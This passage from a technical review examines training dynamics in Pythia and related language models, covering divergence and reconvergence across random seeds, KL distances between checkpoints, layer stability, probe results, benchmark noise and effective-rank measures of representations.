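Two other sets of models show parts of the same sequence. In the five GPT-2-style runs of Chang and colleagues, the correlation between the runs' log-probabilities is highest when the models match word frequencies. It dips as they approach 5-gram predictions, then rises steadily for the rest of training. The dip is shallow, and correlations stay above 0.95 throughout, but KL divergence can detect differences that correlation does not. Fehlauer and colleagues give the example of two models that both predict from word frequencies, one favouring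 common words more strongly. Their log-probabilities would correlate almost perfectly although their distributions differ. Conversely, two untrained models have a correlation near zero although both distributions are close to uniform.

The second set is MultiBERT, a group of BERT models trained with different seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues repeated their measurement on these models and again found divergence followed by slow reconvergence. However, MultiBERT has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000, so it is impossible to tell from these models whether the seeds first converged or how sharp the divergence was.

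### Closer to the data, further from each other

The loss of the Pythia models falls throughout training, including the steps in which the seeds diverge. All the seeds are therefore getting closer to the true distribution of text while getting further from one another. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that after "She poured him a cup of" the next word is "tea" 45% of the time, "coffee" 45% and "the" 10%, and that two models A and B go through three stages:

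| Stage | A: tea, coffee, the | B: tea, coffee, the | KL from data to each model | KL between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Early use of context | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.21 |
| Later training | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

At first both models make the same large mistake, so they agree perfectly. Both then learn that the next word should be a drink, which removes most of their error, but one is biased towards tea and the other towards coffee. They agree again only when each corrects its bias.

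Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, express this relation exactly. Suppose we pool several models by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to one. If p is the true distribution, qₛ the prediction of seed s and q̄ the pooled prediction, then

average of KL(p‖qₛ) = KL(p‖q̄) + average of KL(q̄‖qₛ).

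The left side is the average error of a single model. It is the sum of the error left after pooling, which is roughly the error the seeds share, and the disagreement between the seeds. In the top row of the example, all 1.15 nats are shared error. In the middle row, nearly all of the remaining 0.053 nats are disagreement, because the two models err in opposite directions and their pool almost matches the data.

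Real models keep a much larger shared error than this, but the identity still helps explain the phases. At step 256 the seeds all have the same main defect, which is that they ignore context. As they correct it, a smaller error that differs from seed to seed takes its place. The identity also limits how far apart the seeds can be, since their disagreement can't exceed their average error. Models that fitted the data perfectly would therefore have to agree with each other, but small models remain far from a perfect fit, so nothing forces their predictions to converge again.

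### The effect of model size

Larger models reconverge faster after step 2,000. In the smallest models, the distance between runs with different seeds mostly levels off at that point and ends up similar to its value at step 0. In the conference version of their paper, Fehlauer and colleagues instead write that these models end with a "higher" convergence value than they began with. Taken literally, that would mean the runs become more alike, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that they don't reach a shared solution. Another version of the paper has "similar" in place of "higher", which is consistent with that conclusion.

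The small models end training as far apart as they began, but this does not mean that they learned nothing. Before training, their predictions differ by about the same small amount in every context. By the end, their predictions are nearly identical in some contexts and very different in others.

Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution. Later evidence suggests a gradual effect rather than a threshold. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement between fully trained models on web text from August 2026, which was too recent to be in the training data. Disagreement between Pythia models trained with different seeds fell in proportion to N^−0.14, where N is the number of parameters, so models ten times larger disagreed about 27% less. In DataDecide and Delphi, two other families with several seeds, the exponents were between −0.15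 and −0.20. Disagreement fell more slowly with size on tokens that are hard to predict.

By the end of training, the seed affects a model's predictions less than its size does. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated the KL divergence between models from the probabilities the models give to 10,000 whole passages from the Pile. After excluding the two runs with loss spikes, they found that seven finished 410M models with different seeds were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. Pythia models of different sizes, from 410M to 6.9B, were between 0.15 and 1.7 bits per byte apart.

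The reason the larger models reconverge is less certain. Pythia's learning rate falls during most of this phase, and smaller updates alone could reduce the random differences between seeds. Because of the changing learning rate, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not track disagreement over training in Pythia. They tracked it in their own small character-level models, where it changed little once the training text exceeded 25 bytes per parameter. At roughly four bytes per token, a 410M Pythia model passes that ratio near step 1,200, before it starts to reconverge. Character-level models may behave differently, but given this result, the larger Pythia models may reconverge more because of the falling learning rate than because of the additional text.

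### Which words the seeds disagree about

Fehlauer and colleagues also grouped contexts by the actual next word. In the first two phases the groups behave alike, as expected of models that don't yet use context. They behave differently once runs with different seeds start to diverge.

Agreement between seeds depends most on how common the next token is. The seeds stay close together through the divergence phase when the token is common, but when it is rare they move sharply apart and finish further from one another than they were at step 0. Averages over all text therefore understate how much the seeds differ on rare tokens.

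Parts of speech follow a similar pattern. The seeds agree more when the next word is a determiner, pronoun, preposition or modal verb such as "can", and less when it is a noun, adjective or other verb. Even at 410M, the seeds finish no closer together on nouns than they began, whether singular, plural or proper. They converge more on verbs, though less on participles such as "taking" and "taken" than on "takes", "took" and "take". Because function words are also common words, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included frequency, part of speech and model size. Frequency still had an effect after step 256, and the main results held.

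The KL divergence between seeds is lowest, between 0.01 and 0.06, before word endings such as "ied" and "oration", because the preceding letters leave few possibilities. It is about 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the range, and highest, above 1.4, before fragments such as "LEY" and "agn".

The last grouping uses a token's final surprisal, the negative log-probability that the finished model gives it. Seeds converge strongly on tokens with very low surprisal, but surprisal makes little difference between 1 bit and more than 8 bits. Chang and colleagues found a more general relation in their GPT-2-style models, with a correlation of 0.45 between a token's final surprisal and how much its learning curve varied across runs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because they followed the probability of the correct token throughout training, whereas KL divergence covers every token the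 model might have predicted.

### Agreement on answers

Differences in probabilities matter most when they change what a model would answer, so Fehlauer and colleagues also compared runs on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. They rescaled each model's probabilities for the two sentences to sum to one. For example, a model that gives the grammatical sentence three times the probability of the other would have the distribution (0.75, 0.25). The KL divergence between different runs' distributions went through broadly the same phases as on ordinary text.

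Van der Wal and colleagues compared only the models' answers. They measured inter-seed agreement as the kappa between each seed's answers and those of seed 0. On two sets of science questions, ARC (Easy) and SciQ, this agreement peaks at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then drops to about 0.5 by around step 10,000 and stays there until the end of training. If the models choose each of four options equally often, two seeds give the same answer to about 78% of the questions at the peak and about 63% later.

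At the peak the models have only just begun to do better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the high agreement is an artefact of all the models starting from the same wrong baseline answer. The scoring method makes this plausible. The test computes the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. A model that has learned little beyond word frequencies will give higher probabilities to short options made of common words, whatever the question. Asked which gas plants absorb, it will rate "water" as more probable than "carbon dioxide", and so will the same model trained with any other seed.

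Kappa corrects for a shared preference for option A, but not for a shared tendency to pick the option with the most common words, because that option may be A in one question and C in the next. Chance agreement therefore stays near 25%, and kappa counts the agreement this tendency produces as real. As the models begin to use the question, they lose the tendency and start to get different questions right, so agreement falls while accuracy rises.

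A kappa of 0.5 is still more than accuracy alone would produce. If two models each answered 60% of four-option questions correctly, independently of each other, and their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or about 41%, of the questions, for a kappa of 0.22. Less accurate models would agree less. Two runs with a kappa of 0.5 must therefore get more of the same questions right, or give more of the same wrong answers, than independent models would.

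The kappa and KL curves have similar shapes but turn at different steps. By KL divergence, the seeds are closest near step 256 and are already moving apart by step 1,000, when kappa peaks. This is possible because probabilities can shift a good deal without changing which of the four options ranks first. The curves also differ late in training, when kappa stays flat even at 410M, where the KL divergence between seeds falls. One likely reason is that the seeds agree on the function words and word endings that fill ordinary text, but not on the nouns that determine answers to science questions. Near-ties between options, where a tiny difference in probability changes the answer, may also contribute.

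Runs with different seeds diverge early on both measures, by about step 2,000 in their probabilities and by about step 10,000 in their answers. For small models, "late divergence" between seeds can therefore only mean that the runs never become similar again.

### How far the results extend

The four phases are based on a text sample of only 4,662 tokens, slightly more than two of Pythia's 2,048-token training sequences. The sample seems large enough to show phases this pronounced, since the models make a prediction at every position, but the figures for individual parts of speech are based on far fewer tokens. The text is mostly English and includes a piece of computer code, so the phases may look different in other languages. The method also can't compare model families with different vocabularies, because KL divergence requires both distributions to cover the same tokens.

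The comparison also cannot show whether starting parameters or batches drive the seeds apart, because each PolyPythias seed changes both. Three of EleutherAI's six extra 160M runs were supposed to isolate the effect of starting weights by changing nothing else, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that those weights were apparently reset. At step 0 they are as far from the original model's as independent random weights should be, but at step 1 they match the original's exactly. The data order is also the same, so these runs seem to differ only in a trace of the first update, which the training program kept in the running averages it uses to scale later updates. The main PolyPythias runs that Tang and colleagues checked, seeds 1 to 3, do have different starting weights.

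This undermines at least one published comparison. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the extra runs to study which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training, and found slightly more variation with data order than with starting weights. But the runs meant to vary the starting weights all began from the original run's weights, so they could not have shown the effect of changing them.

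Experiments outside Pythia suggest that varying either the starting weights or the data order is enough to make runs differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for five 300M-parameter models per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two variances had added, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Pooling the models' predictions also gave most of its usual benefit when only one source varied, so the models must have disagreed in both cases. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3B-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. These results are for finished models, so they don't settle what causes the early divergence in Pythia.

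Even an identical seed may not produce the same model. Tang and colleagues retrained the 160M model with its original starting weights, data order and software version, but on 8 graphics processors instead of EleutherAI's 32. This hardware change alters the order in which numbers are added, causing tiny rounding differences that can grow over training. The researchers then tested how readily one model picked up an artificial preference for an animal when trained on number sequences from the other. The preference transferred between the original and its rerun only about as strongly as between models that share their starting weights but not their data order.

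## When behaviour and layers settle within one run

Separately trained copies of a small model stop moving apart fairly early, but each copy may still be changing. Researchers check this by comparing each checkpoint in a run with the next one or the final one. By most of these measures, Pythia models change much less after about step 10,000. But their weights keep drifting, their predictions keep shifting back and forth, and their answers to test questions keep getting closer to the final ones until training ends.

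### Measuring the distance between checkpoints

The KL estimates that Kishino and colleagues gave for seeds and model sizes come from a method that also works for checkpoints of a single run. It turns every model into a list of 10,000 numbers. They took 10,000 passages from the Pile, 972 bytes long on average, and computed the log-probability that a model gives to each passage as a whole. For passages x₁ to x_N, this log-likelihood vector is

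ℓ = (log p(x₁), …, log p(x_N)).

They then centred the vectors, subtracting each model's average over all passages and, for each passage, the average over all models. If qᵢ and qⱼ are the centred vectors of two models,

KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / 2N.

The right-hand side is half the variance, across passages, of the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Suppose model A gives three passages log-probabilities that are 1, 2 and 3 nats higher than model B's. The variance of these differences is 2/3, so the estimated KL divergence is 1/3 of a nat per passage. If A's log-probabilities were 2 nats higher on every passage, the estimate would be zero. The method therefore detects changes in how probable passages are relative to one another, but not a uniform gain on all of them.

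The method can also compare models with different vocabularies, because it uses the probability of a whole passage. The choice of passages from the Pile matters little. With a fresh sample of 10,000 passages, the distances between checkpoints of Pythia-410M correlated at 0.99 with the original distances.

Dividing by the average passage length gives a result in bits per byte. For comparison, Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the text itself at about 0.71 bits per byte.

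| Models compared | Median KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Finished Pythia-410M models with different seeds | 0.12 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Finished Pythia models of different sizes | 0.48 |
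| Two models picked at random from about 1,000 | 2.2 |

By this scale, neighbouring checkpoints are close together, but the changes between them are not negligible. In Pythia-410M, 1,000 steps of training produced a KL divergence of 0.069 bits per byte from step 10,000, 0.053 from step 50,000 and 0.023 from step 100,000. The figure at step 50,000, a third of the way through the run, is nearly half the divergence between seeds.

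### Movement that mostly cancels out

How far such a model travels depends on whether the changes add up. Kishino and colleagues measured how the squared distance from a starting step t₀ grows with time, on the assumption that

squared distance ∝ (t − t₀)^c.

Steady movement in one direction gives an exponent c of 2. A random walk, in which every step has a new random direction, gives 1. Physicists call this ordinary diffusion or Brownian motion. An exponent between 0 and 1 is subdiffusive, meaning later movements tend to undo earlier ones. Since the KL estimate is proportional to squared distance, the KL divergence grows with the same exponent.

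They computed one exponent for the weights and one for the log-likelihood vectors, using the checkpoints from step 120,000 to step 130,000:

| Size | Exponent for weights | Exponent for behaviour | Growth in KL when the gap is ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 1.1 | 0.15 | 1.4 times |
| 1B | 0.83 | 0.20 | 1.6 times |
| 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.21 | 1.6 times |
| 2.8B | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.8 times |
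| 6.9B | 0.92 | 0.33 | 2.1 times |

The weights therefore move roughly as in a random walk, while the models' behaviour is strongly subdiffusive. Near step 100,000, Pythia-410M's behaviour changes by a KL of 0.023 bits per byte over 1,000 steps. In a random walk, the KL over 10,000 steps would be ten times as large, at 0.23, or about twice the distance between seeds. With an exponent of 0.15, it is only about 0.03. Earlier in training the exponents are higher, at about 1.2 for weights and 0.8 for behaviour, so changes in behaviour do add up then.

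The exponent measures how the distance between checkpoints grows with the number of steps between them, so it can be low even when the back-and-forth movement is large. If a model's predictions only jittered around a fixed point, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would differ as much as checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, and the exponent would be zero however large the jitter. So the table shows that less of the 410M model's late movement accumulates, but not that it is the most settled of the five. The exponents also describe only a short stretch of training, when the learning rate had fallen below a sixth of its peak. The analysis includes no model smaller than 410M, so it has no exponents for the smaller models most prone to late problems.

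### How weights can drift without changing behaviour

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. In a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, the output depends only on the product of a and b. The pairs (2, 3), (1.5, 4) and (1, 6) all multiply the input by 6, and a run could drift from one to the next without changing the output. Kishino and colleagues note that two hidden units can also trade places, along with all their connections, and leave the output unchanged. They link this redundancy to flat directions, along which the weights can move with almost no change in the loss. The data constrain the weights only in the other directions, where a change would alter the model's predictions.

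Kishino and colleagues summarise the effect by dividing the behaviour exponent by the weight exponent, which gives 0.14 at 410M and 0.36 at 6.9B. Doubling the distance travelled in weight space increases the distance in log-likelihood space by only about 10% at 410M and about 28% at 6.9B. They call their account of the causes preliminary, and it isn't clear why the ratio is higher in larger models.

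A separate analysis of the weights supports the comparison with a random walk and extends it to smaller models. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) used Pythia checkpoints at 70M, 160M and 410M, from step 7,000 to step 129,000. They checked whether each weight's change over the latest 1,000 steps had the same sign as its net change over the next 5,000. Across the large weight matrices, recent movement predicted very little. In the 70M model, the signs at one stage agreed less than half the time, so the weights were more likely to reverse direction than to continue. Biases and normalisation parameters, a tiny share of the model, moved more predictably, as did some small groups of weights that changed over the course of training.

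### When small disturbances stop growing

A run can also be settled when a slight disturbance no longer changes where it ends up. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They trained a model with 76.8 million parameters for 5,000 steps on web text. At each of ten checkpoints, they copied the model, changed the copy's weights by about one part in 100,000, and trained both versions on the same batches.

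When the weights were disturbed at step 2,000, the two versions had different top predictions at 35.7% of positions after 200 more steps, although their losses were almost equal. The same disturbance at step 4,000 had far less effect. After 1,000 further steps, versions that separated at step 2,000 differed on about 27% of top predictions, compared with 1% to 1.5% for those that separated at step 4,000. Disturbing the optimiser's running averages instead of the weights had similar effects.

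Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more seeds. In each run, they selected a sensitive checkpoint between steps 1,500 and 3,500 and an insensitive one at step 4,000 or 5,000. These step numbers don't carry over to Pythia, because step 4,000 is four fifths of the way through a 5,000-step run. Across the ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated at 0.98 with how far the two versions' updates separated, so the run may have become less sensitive mainly because its updates were shrinking.

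The experiment also shows that accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. On 200 two-option questions about everyday physics, the disturbance at step 2,000 changed 28 answers, yet accuracy was 56.0% both times. Fourteen answers must have gone from wrong to right and fourteen from right to wrong.

### Answers compared with the final checkpoint

Self-consistency is the kappa between a checkpoint's answers and those of the last checkpoint, and it tracks individual answers over a whole run. On the science questions in ARC (Easy) and SciQ, van der Wal and colleagues found that it rises to about 0.5 by step 1,000, stays level until about step 10,000, and then climbs until the end of training. They interpret the final climb as the models settling on their final answers. The end of the plateau is approximate because they tested no checkpoints between steps 3,000 and 13,000.

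Accuracy rises during the plateau, so the answers must be changing even though self-consistency is not. Self-consistency probably stays level because, as the models stop favouring options made of common words and start to use the question, they lose some chance matches with their final answers and gain about as many other matches.

The plateau is at about the same level as the agreement between finished models with different seeds, a kappa of about 0.5. A checkpoint at step 10,000 therefore predicts its own run's final answers no better than a finished model with another seed does. A run's answers become more like its own final ones than like another run's only later, during what looks like the stable part of training.

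This is consistent with the subdiffusion that Kishino and colleagues found, because the two results cover different spans. Theirs shows little net change in a model's behaviour during 10,000 steps near the end of training. Self-consistency compares step 10,000 with step 143,000, and changes too slow to notice over 1,000 steps can become large over that span. Part of the rise may also come from the falling learning rate, since checkpoints that scatter less widely around the same point will agree more often.

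### What probes recover

The linguistic information inside the models settles sooner than their answers do. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on seven tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding which word depends on which, finding which expressions refer to the same thing, recognising names, tagging words by meaning, judging sentiment and classifying topics. Each probe takes a weighted mix of all the model's layers as input and learns the weights along with the task.

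They scored the probes by macro-F1 and codelength. Macro-F1 combines how many of a probe's labels are correct with how many of the true labels it finds, and counts rare and common classes equally. Codelength is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the probe and the labels it gets wrong. They divided it by the codelength of a probe trained on the untrained model, because probes can learn to produce the right labels even from random representations. Lower ratios mean that the information is easier to extract.

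Both scores begin to improve around step 1,000 and change fastest before step 10,000. After that they stay roughly level on most tasks, except in the smallest models, where some of the information later becomes harder to recover. Models above 100 million parameters end with codelength ratios 5 to 10 percentage points lower than smaller ones on tasks that depend on meaning, such as recognising names and judging sentiment, but about the same on grammatical tasks. The timing hardly depends on size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between the macro-F1 curves of different model sizes.

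The angle between successive probes shows whether the information also stays in the same place. At 0° two probes read the same directions in the model's representations, and at 90° they have none in common. The angle grows until about step 1,000, remains high until step 10,000 with a peak near step 2,000, and then shrinks to about 20° by the end. The directions are therefore still shifting slightly while the scores stay level, though some of the remaining angle may arise because training a probe twice need not give exactly the same result.

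### Layers that settle early and late

The best-known evidence that larger models settle sooner comes from *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024), which followed each layer of five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A transformer layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network called an MLP, and each adds its output to the representation of every token. The researchers recorded these outputs, or activations, on the last batch of the training data and compared those from every checkpoint with those from the final one.

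Their measure was centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let A be a table with one row per token and one column per dimension, holding a layer's activations at some checkpoint after subtracting the average of each column, and let B be the same table at the final checkpoint. Then

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens are arranged in the same way relative to one another, even if the whole arrangement has been rotated or enlarged. A layer could therefore rotate its representations and keep a CKA of 1, whereas the angle between probes would register the change.

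A fifth of the way through training, near step 28,600, the 2.8B model's average CKA with its final state was about 0.8 for MLPs and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models. The smaller models' layers also approached their final state less steadily, and many reached it only towards the end. At every size, layers near the input settled before later ones.

*Layer by Layer* (2025) also finds that Pythia's layers near the input change very little after the initial phase, and that the largest changes over the rest of training occur in the middle of the network. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that two measures of a layer's overall geometry mostly stabilise within the first quarter of training: how evenly the representations spread over the available directions, and how much of their variance lies along the main one. In the same models, RankMe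 rises and then falls.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues wanted to know why small models settle late, and looked for an answer in effective rank. A wide matrix can have a higher effective rank than a narrow one simply because it has more directions to use. They therefore divided it by the number of hidden dimensions H to get the proportional effective rank:

PER = effective rank / H.

A matrix with 512 dimensions and an effective rank of 486 has a PER of 0.95. The MLP matrices in Pythia are four times as long in one dimension as in the other, and their effective rank cannot exceed the shorter dimension, so their PER can approach 1 only if H is the shorter one. The study computed PER for the matrices that produce each layer's output and for the gradients used to update them. In larger models, the PER of the weights was slightly higher and levelled off early. In smaller models, it kept falling,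 mainly in the later layers.

To relate the two findings, they sorted the layers of each model with thresholds that they set by hand:

- A layer settles early if its CKA reaches 0.45 within the first 10% of training.
- Its weights have a high PER if they end training at 0.95 or more.
- Its gradients have a high PER if they reach 90% of the largest value that any layer has at the end.

They then computed Matthews correlation coefficients between settling early and having a high PER. The coefficient is 1 if the two labels match for every layer, and 0 if they are unrelated.

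| Size | Attention weights | MLP weights | Attention gradients | MLP gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 160M | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 410M | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 1.4B | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 2.8B | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The correlations are strong for attention at nearly every size, but weak for MLP weights except at 70M. Diehl Martinez and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to PER varying little in the larger models, where nearly all MLP layers have a high PER.

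The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem because Pythia-70M has only six layers, so each coefficient in the top row comes from six pairs of labels. A single mismatched layer would give the 0.63 for its MLP weights if just one or two of the six layers had the rarer label. One layer moving from just above a threshold to just below it could therefore change the result substantially.

Depth could also produce the correlation between effective rank and settling time without any direct link between them. Later layers settle late, and in small models they also have a falling effective rank. Diehl Martinez and colleagues say that their result is correlational, and they propose raising a layer's effective rank to see if the layer then settles sooner.

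### Telling noise from change

Task scores go up and down between checkpoints even when a model is not getting better or worse overall. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, measured how much, in seven models from 150 million to 13 billion parameters. The models had learned from about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and computer code, and most of their checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart. If L(t) is the score at checkpoint t and there are m checkpoints, the average fluctuation is

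MTV = (1 / (m − 1)) Σ |L(t + 1) − L(t)|.

They also measured how much a model's outputs changed from one checkpoint to the next, whether or not the answers were correct. In the last fifth of training, neither measure was consistently smaller in larger models. The answers to many questions still alternated between right and wrong at that stage.

For the 13B model, the multiple-choice score over this last fifth had a mean of 0.507 and a standard deviation of 0.029. The average score across all tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.006. If the fluctuations at two checkpoints are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.04 for multiple choice. Two checkpoints would then have to differ by about 0.08 before the gap was clearly more than noise. For the average across all tasks, a difference of about 0.02 would be enough.

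Such fluctuations are expected when many answers are near-ties. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them change between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next, each equally likely to go either way. The score will typically move by about √200 / 1,000, or 1.4 percentage points, even though the model has not improved or declined. Scores on a shorter test will fluctuate more.

Averaging the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise. In one setting, it cut the standard deviation of the 13B model's overall score from 0.006 to 0.004 and raised the score from 0.477 to 0.483. *MaP* (2025) combines this averaging with repeated sampling of a model's answers, because some of the noise comes from the weights and some from the test. It also checks for a real trend using the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. The correlation is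 1 if each checkpoint scores higher than the one before, and close to 0 if the scores have no upward or downward trend.

Some late changes are too large to be noise of this sort. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3, an open model family with public checkpoints, on questions where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer is 8. A model that continues the pattern instead of doing the arithmetic answers 4. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks were steady throughout.

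Wen and colleagues found that a single training step does not cause such a switch, even at a high learning rate, and that averaging five checkpoints reduces the swings but does not remove them. They suggest that shallow and general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one prevails. The 7-billion-parameter model switched less on several tests because it kept giving the shallow answer throughout. Models the size of those in PolyPythias might do the same, in which case their steadiness on these questions would reflect a lack of ability.

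### Studies that name phases

No study seems to report early change, a stable middle and late divergence as one named sequence. Several studies divide training into stages, but each covers only part of this sequence or defines its stages differently.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues divide training into initialisation, accelerated learning and a maturity plateau, with no later phase of decline or divergence. Word representations level off near their final position after roughly 100 billion tokens in Pythia and roughly 2 trillion in OLMo 3. OLMo 3 takes about twenty times as much text to reach this point, but both models reach it about a third of the way through their runs. Closeness to the final checkpoint may therefore depend more on how much of the run remains than on how much the model has learned.

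*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) also finds three stages, in Pythia models from 14M to 12B, using a measure of complexity from fractal geometry. The measure drops quickly while models learn short word sequences, rises as they begin to use longer context, and then slowly declines. The paper interprets the final decline as a sign of better generalisation and notes that some models never reach it.

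The closest match is *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), in which Elgaar and Amiri trained their own Pythia models on 300 billion tokens. They trained five sizes from 14M to 410M on four orderings of the same text: random, by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, and by verb variety. At 1B they compared only the random and verb-variety orderings. They computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a training map with five hidden states. Runs with different orderings went through the same sequence of states and differed mainly in how long they spent in each.

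Elgaar and Amiri also tracked the singular values of the unembedding matrix, so their study comes close to comparing phases with effective rank. With randomly ordered text, their measure rose sharply late in training in models of up to 160M parameters. The result is an ordered sequence of states with a late disturbance in small models, but the states are based only on the weights. Weights can change a lot with little effect on predictions, so a change of state need not coincide with a change in the model's behaviour.

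## Effective rank of representations during training

A model's representations are closer to its behaviour than its weights are, because the unembedding matrix turns the last layer's representation of a text directly into next-token scores. In Pythia, the number of directions these representations use drops steeply in the first few hundred steps, then grows, and later shrinks again, at least in the larger models. The early changes fit fairly well with what the models are learning at the time. The late shrinkage is harder to interpret because it coincides with improvement in one model and decline in another.

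### How to compute RankMe

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed the measure as a way to compare image models without labelled test data. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, applied it to checkpoints of language models. Their calculation has six steps:

1. Run 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through the checkpoint.
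2. Take the last layer's representation of the last token in each passage. This gives a table F with M = 15,000 rows and d columns, one for each dimension of the model's representations.
3. Centre the table by subtracting each column's average.
4. Form the covariance matrix C = FᵀF / M, which records how the dimensions vary together.
5. Find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d, the variances along d perpendicular directions, and divide each by their sum to get shares pᵢ.
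6. Compute RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If the variance is spread evenly over exactly 50 directions, RankMe is 50. Li and colleagues use the last token's representation because it can draw on the whole passage and directly determines the next prediction. Centring removes whatever all the representations have in common. Without it, a large shared component would count as a dominant direction, even though it doesn't distinguish one text from another.

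The companion measure, which Li and colleagues write as α_ReQ, describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. With the eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, it is the exponent α in

λᵢ ∝ i^−α.

If α is 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and if α is 2, it is a hundredth. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, RankMe would be about 180 in the first case and 5 in the second, so RankMe normally falls as α rises. With 2,000 dimensions, an α of 1 would give a RankMe of about 280, so α is the better measure for comparing models of different widths. However, α assumes that the eigenvalues follow a power law. Garrido and colleagues point out that the assumptions behind this measure fail when representations collapse onto a few directions, which happens early in training.

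### One name for several quantities

Garrido and colleagues compute the shares from the singular values of the table of representations, while Li and colleagues use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. For a centred table, these eigenvalues are the squared singular values divided by M, which cancels out in the shares. For singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, squaring lowers the effective rank from about 2.6 to about 1.3.

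Effective rank can even rise under one formula and fall under the other. Suppose an early checkpoint has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, and a later checkpoint has thirty equal singular values. Effective rank then falls from 89 to 30 when computed from the singular values, but rises from 20 to 30 when computed from the eigenvalues.

A further variant, the participation ratio, also starts from the eigenvalues:

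participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

It gives the dominant directions still more weight, and comes to only about 1.1 for singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1. Song and colleagues use it for their phase diagram. Studies also differ in the text and the layers they use:

| Study | Representations | Shares or ratio computed from |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Last token of 15,000 web passages, last layer | Eigenvalues |
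| *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* | About 500,000 tokens of educational web text, every layer | Singular values |
| Song and colleagues | Tokens within one document, deeper half of the layers | Eigenvalues (participation ratio) |

The effective rank of the weights is different from that of the representations, which also depend on the text the model processes. A matrix that leaves every input unchanged has the highest possible effective rank, but if all its inputs lie along one line, so do its outputs. Conversely, several layers with low-rank weights can together spread the representations over many directions, because each layer adds its output to the existing representation.

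A model's MLP matrices can have a high effective rank even when its representations vary along few directions. Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that nearly all the MLP matrices in larger Pythia models have a proportional effective rank of at least 0.95, which they classify as high. Yet by the participation ratio of Song and colleagues, the representations of tokens within a document in the finished Pythia-1.4B vary along only about 27 effective directions out of 2,048 dimensions.

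A low RankMe doesn't necessarily mean that representations carry little information. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared Pythia with Mamba models of the same size, which have a higher RankMe in all but the last layers. They compressed single representations from both models into the same small number of dimensions, reconstructed them, and ran the rest of each model from the reconstruction. The predictions changed by nearly the same amount in both, except at the last layer, where Mamba's changed more. Probes restricted to the same number of dimensions also recovered facts roughly equally well from both.

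### Collapse, expansion and compression

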